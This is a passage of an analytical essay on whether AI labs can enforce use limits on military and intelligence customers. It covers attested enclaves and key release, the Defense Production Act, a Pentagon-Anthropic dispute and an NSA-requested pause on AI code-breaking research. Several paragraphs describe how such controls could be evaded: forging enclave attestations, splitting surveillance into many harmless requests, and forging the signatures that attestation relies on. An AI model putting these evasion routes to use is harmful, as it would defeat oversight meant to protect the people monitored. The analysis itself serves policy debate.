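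A lab could also enforce that condition through attested key release, so that the model would load only in an enclave whose measurement included the filters. But if the lab controls the key manager, it has a kill switch, and Michael's complaint becomes accurate. If the Pentagon controls it, the Pentagon can approve a version without filters. The lab and the Pentagon could instead seal the key-release rules inside an enclave that neither can change, which would come closest to an irreversible commitment. The Pentagon could not then adapt the model in an emergency, so it would have good reason to buy a different one.

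The hardware would also have to resist tampering by the government that owns it. In a private chatbot, the user checks the company's machines. Here the lab would be checking the government's machines, in a building that the government guards and the lab's staff can't enter. Academic researchers have forged enclave attestations with equipment that cost under a thousand dollars, and the military has far more money and skill. The checks might still be worth having, because a deliberate forgery would require a decision by several officials and would be hard to explain to an inspector. They would be better at preventing an office from quietly switching off a filter that annoys it than at preventing a deliberate forgery.

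Attestation cannot show what anybody does with the answers. Three examples make the gap clearer.

- An analyst asks for a summary of fifty intercepted calls. The request looks the same whether the callers are arms dealers abroad or students in Ohio, and whether or not a court approved the interception.
- A program sends the model an image and asks whether it shows a missile launcher. The answer may go to an officer who checks it against other evidence, or straight to a weapon that fires.
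- An agency runs a thousand harmless-looking searches through the model and combines the results in its own database. Each request passes the filter, and the surveillance happens in the database.

Engineers could extend attestation to cover human approval, using an attested program that withholds a targeting answer until an officer signs for it with a personal key. This would record that a person had approved the answer, but not whether they had examined the target or had approved four hundred in an hour. Promises about mass surveillance are harder still to enforce, because whether a use counts as mass surveillance depends on where the data came from and what law applied, and the hardware can measure neither.

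| Arrangement | What the lab learns about use | What the lab can stop | The government's easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems | Almost nothing | Only the supply of new versions | Break the terms unseen, or exclude the lab |
| OpenAI's models through the cloud | What its classifiers and cleared staff notice | Single requests, or the whole service | Press the lab to change its filters |
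| Sealed model with attested filters | That the approved model and filters are running | Requests that the filters recognise | Buy a different model, or use the answers elsewhere |
| Published parameters | Nothing | Nothing | None needed |

The third row's one real advantage is that the lab cannot secretly weaken or tighten filters that outsiders measure, which should reassure a customer that fears hidden guardrails. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic for something like this instead of issuing a designation, and the law required it to consider less intrusive measures. Lin found nothing in the record to show which alternatives it had considered. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude.

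### Could the Defense Production Act force a lab to comply?

Exclusion punishes a lab but lets it keep its promise, whereas Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, would have forced the lab to break it. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and carry them out ahead of other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to 10,000 dollars or a year in prison. Congress has to renew the act's main powers periodically, so any order would depend on those powers being in force.

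Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, analysed the threat for Lawfare the week Hegseth made it. He distinguished between two demands the government might make, one for the existing Claude without the contractual limits and the other for Anthropic to train a different Claude without the built-in refusals.

The government has the better case on the first demand. Claude is an existing product, the Pentagon was already buying it, and the Act allows orders to anyone capable of performing them. Anthropic's best reply relies on the Commerce Department's rules, which let a supplier turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could say that its limits on use are among those terms. The government would answer that the exception is meant for ordinary commercial terms such as price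 and payment, and that suppliers could defeat the Act if they were allowed to write their own exceptions into contracts. No court has decided this question for software. Anthropic could not resist by technical means, because the Pentagon already had working copies and the limits were only written terms.

The second demand resembles the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple write software for a locked iPhone. The same Commerce rules let a supplier decline an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude without its safeguards would arguably be a new product. Anthropic could also argue, as Apple did, that forcing a company to write code is compelled speech, and the argument may be stronger for a model whose output is language. The main opposing precedent is from March 2020, when President Trump used the Act to direct General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold. But the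 company was already preparing to make them with a partner, so nobody tested whether the Act could force an unwilling firm to build something new.

The Act also does not cover contracts of employment, so the government can order a company to produce something but cannot use the Act to make a particular engineer work on it. During the iPhone dispute, the New York Times reported that some Apple engineers would resign rather than write the FBI's software. Retraining a leading model takes a small number of people with rare skills who could easily find other jobs. Their willingness to leave may protect a promise about how AI is used better than any chip does, but only if they know what they are working on.

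The Pentagon never carried out the threat. Lin treated it as evidence against the government, because a company cannot sensibly be called both indispensable and a saboteur. The appeals court's ruling lets a Secretary exclude a lab that insists on limits, but a Secretary who needs the lab's model could still try to use the Act instead.

### The NSA asks for a pause

The government wanted fewer limits on AI in the Pentagon dispute, but later in 2026 it sought more and got them without a lawsuit. Wheatley (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, writes in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all paused their research on using AI to break encryption after the NSA asked them to. Anthropic stopped in October and the other two in November. Wheatley dates the request to about the start of December, which is too late to explain at least Anthropic's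 pause, so the agency may have asked more than once.

The pause came as the NSA and a group of technology companies warned that several widely used encryption algorithms are weaker than people thought. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptographic signatures, lost more than a fifth of its value. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had added guardrails to their internal and public systems to stop people from using them to find flaws in cryptography. The NSA has a fair argument, because a published method of breaking common encryption would expose banks, hospitals and governments before they could replace it.

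Reuters' sources say the agency wants to go further. It is considering requiring researchers at private labs to hold security clearances before they continue, limiting what commercial models can do in this area, and seeing any new code-breaking discovery first. Reuters could not establish how it would enforce clearances for theoretical research. Security expert Christopher Soghoian gave the critics' view: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Chinese labs may be only about three months behind, and Anthropic's researchers were reportedly very frustrated at having to stop.

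Enclaves and split keys are irrelevant to a request like this, because the NSA wanted companies to stop doing something, not to provide prompts, a signature or a machine. The companies could comply at once because they decide what their staff study and what their models will answer. A lab whose models had filters that nobody could change could not have added the new guardrails, and in this case many people who dislike the Pentagon's conduct towards Anthropic would have wanted it to be able to add them.

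The request could also weaken the hardware designs. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sign their attestations with elliptic-curve signatures, which use the same family of cryptography that protects Bitcoin. The NSA defends American systems and also spies on foreign ones, and Soghoian said that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". If AI research produced a practical way to forge those signatures and the NSA saw it first, the agency could pass off an ordinary server as a genuine enclave without serving an order on any chip maker.
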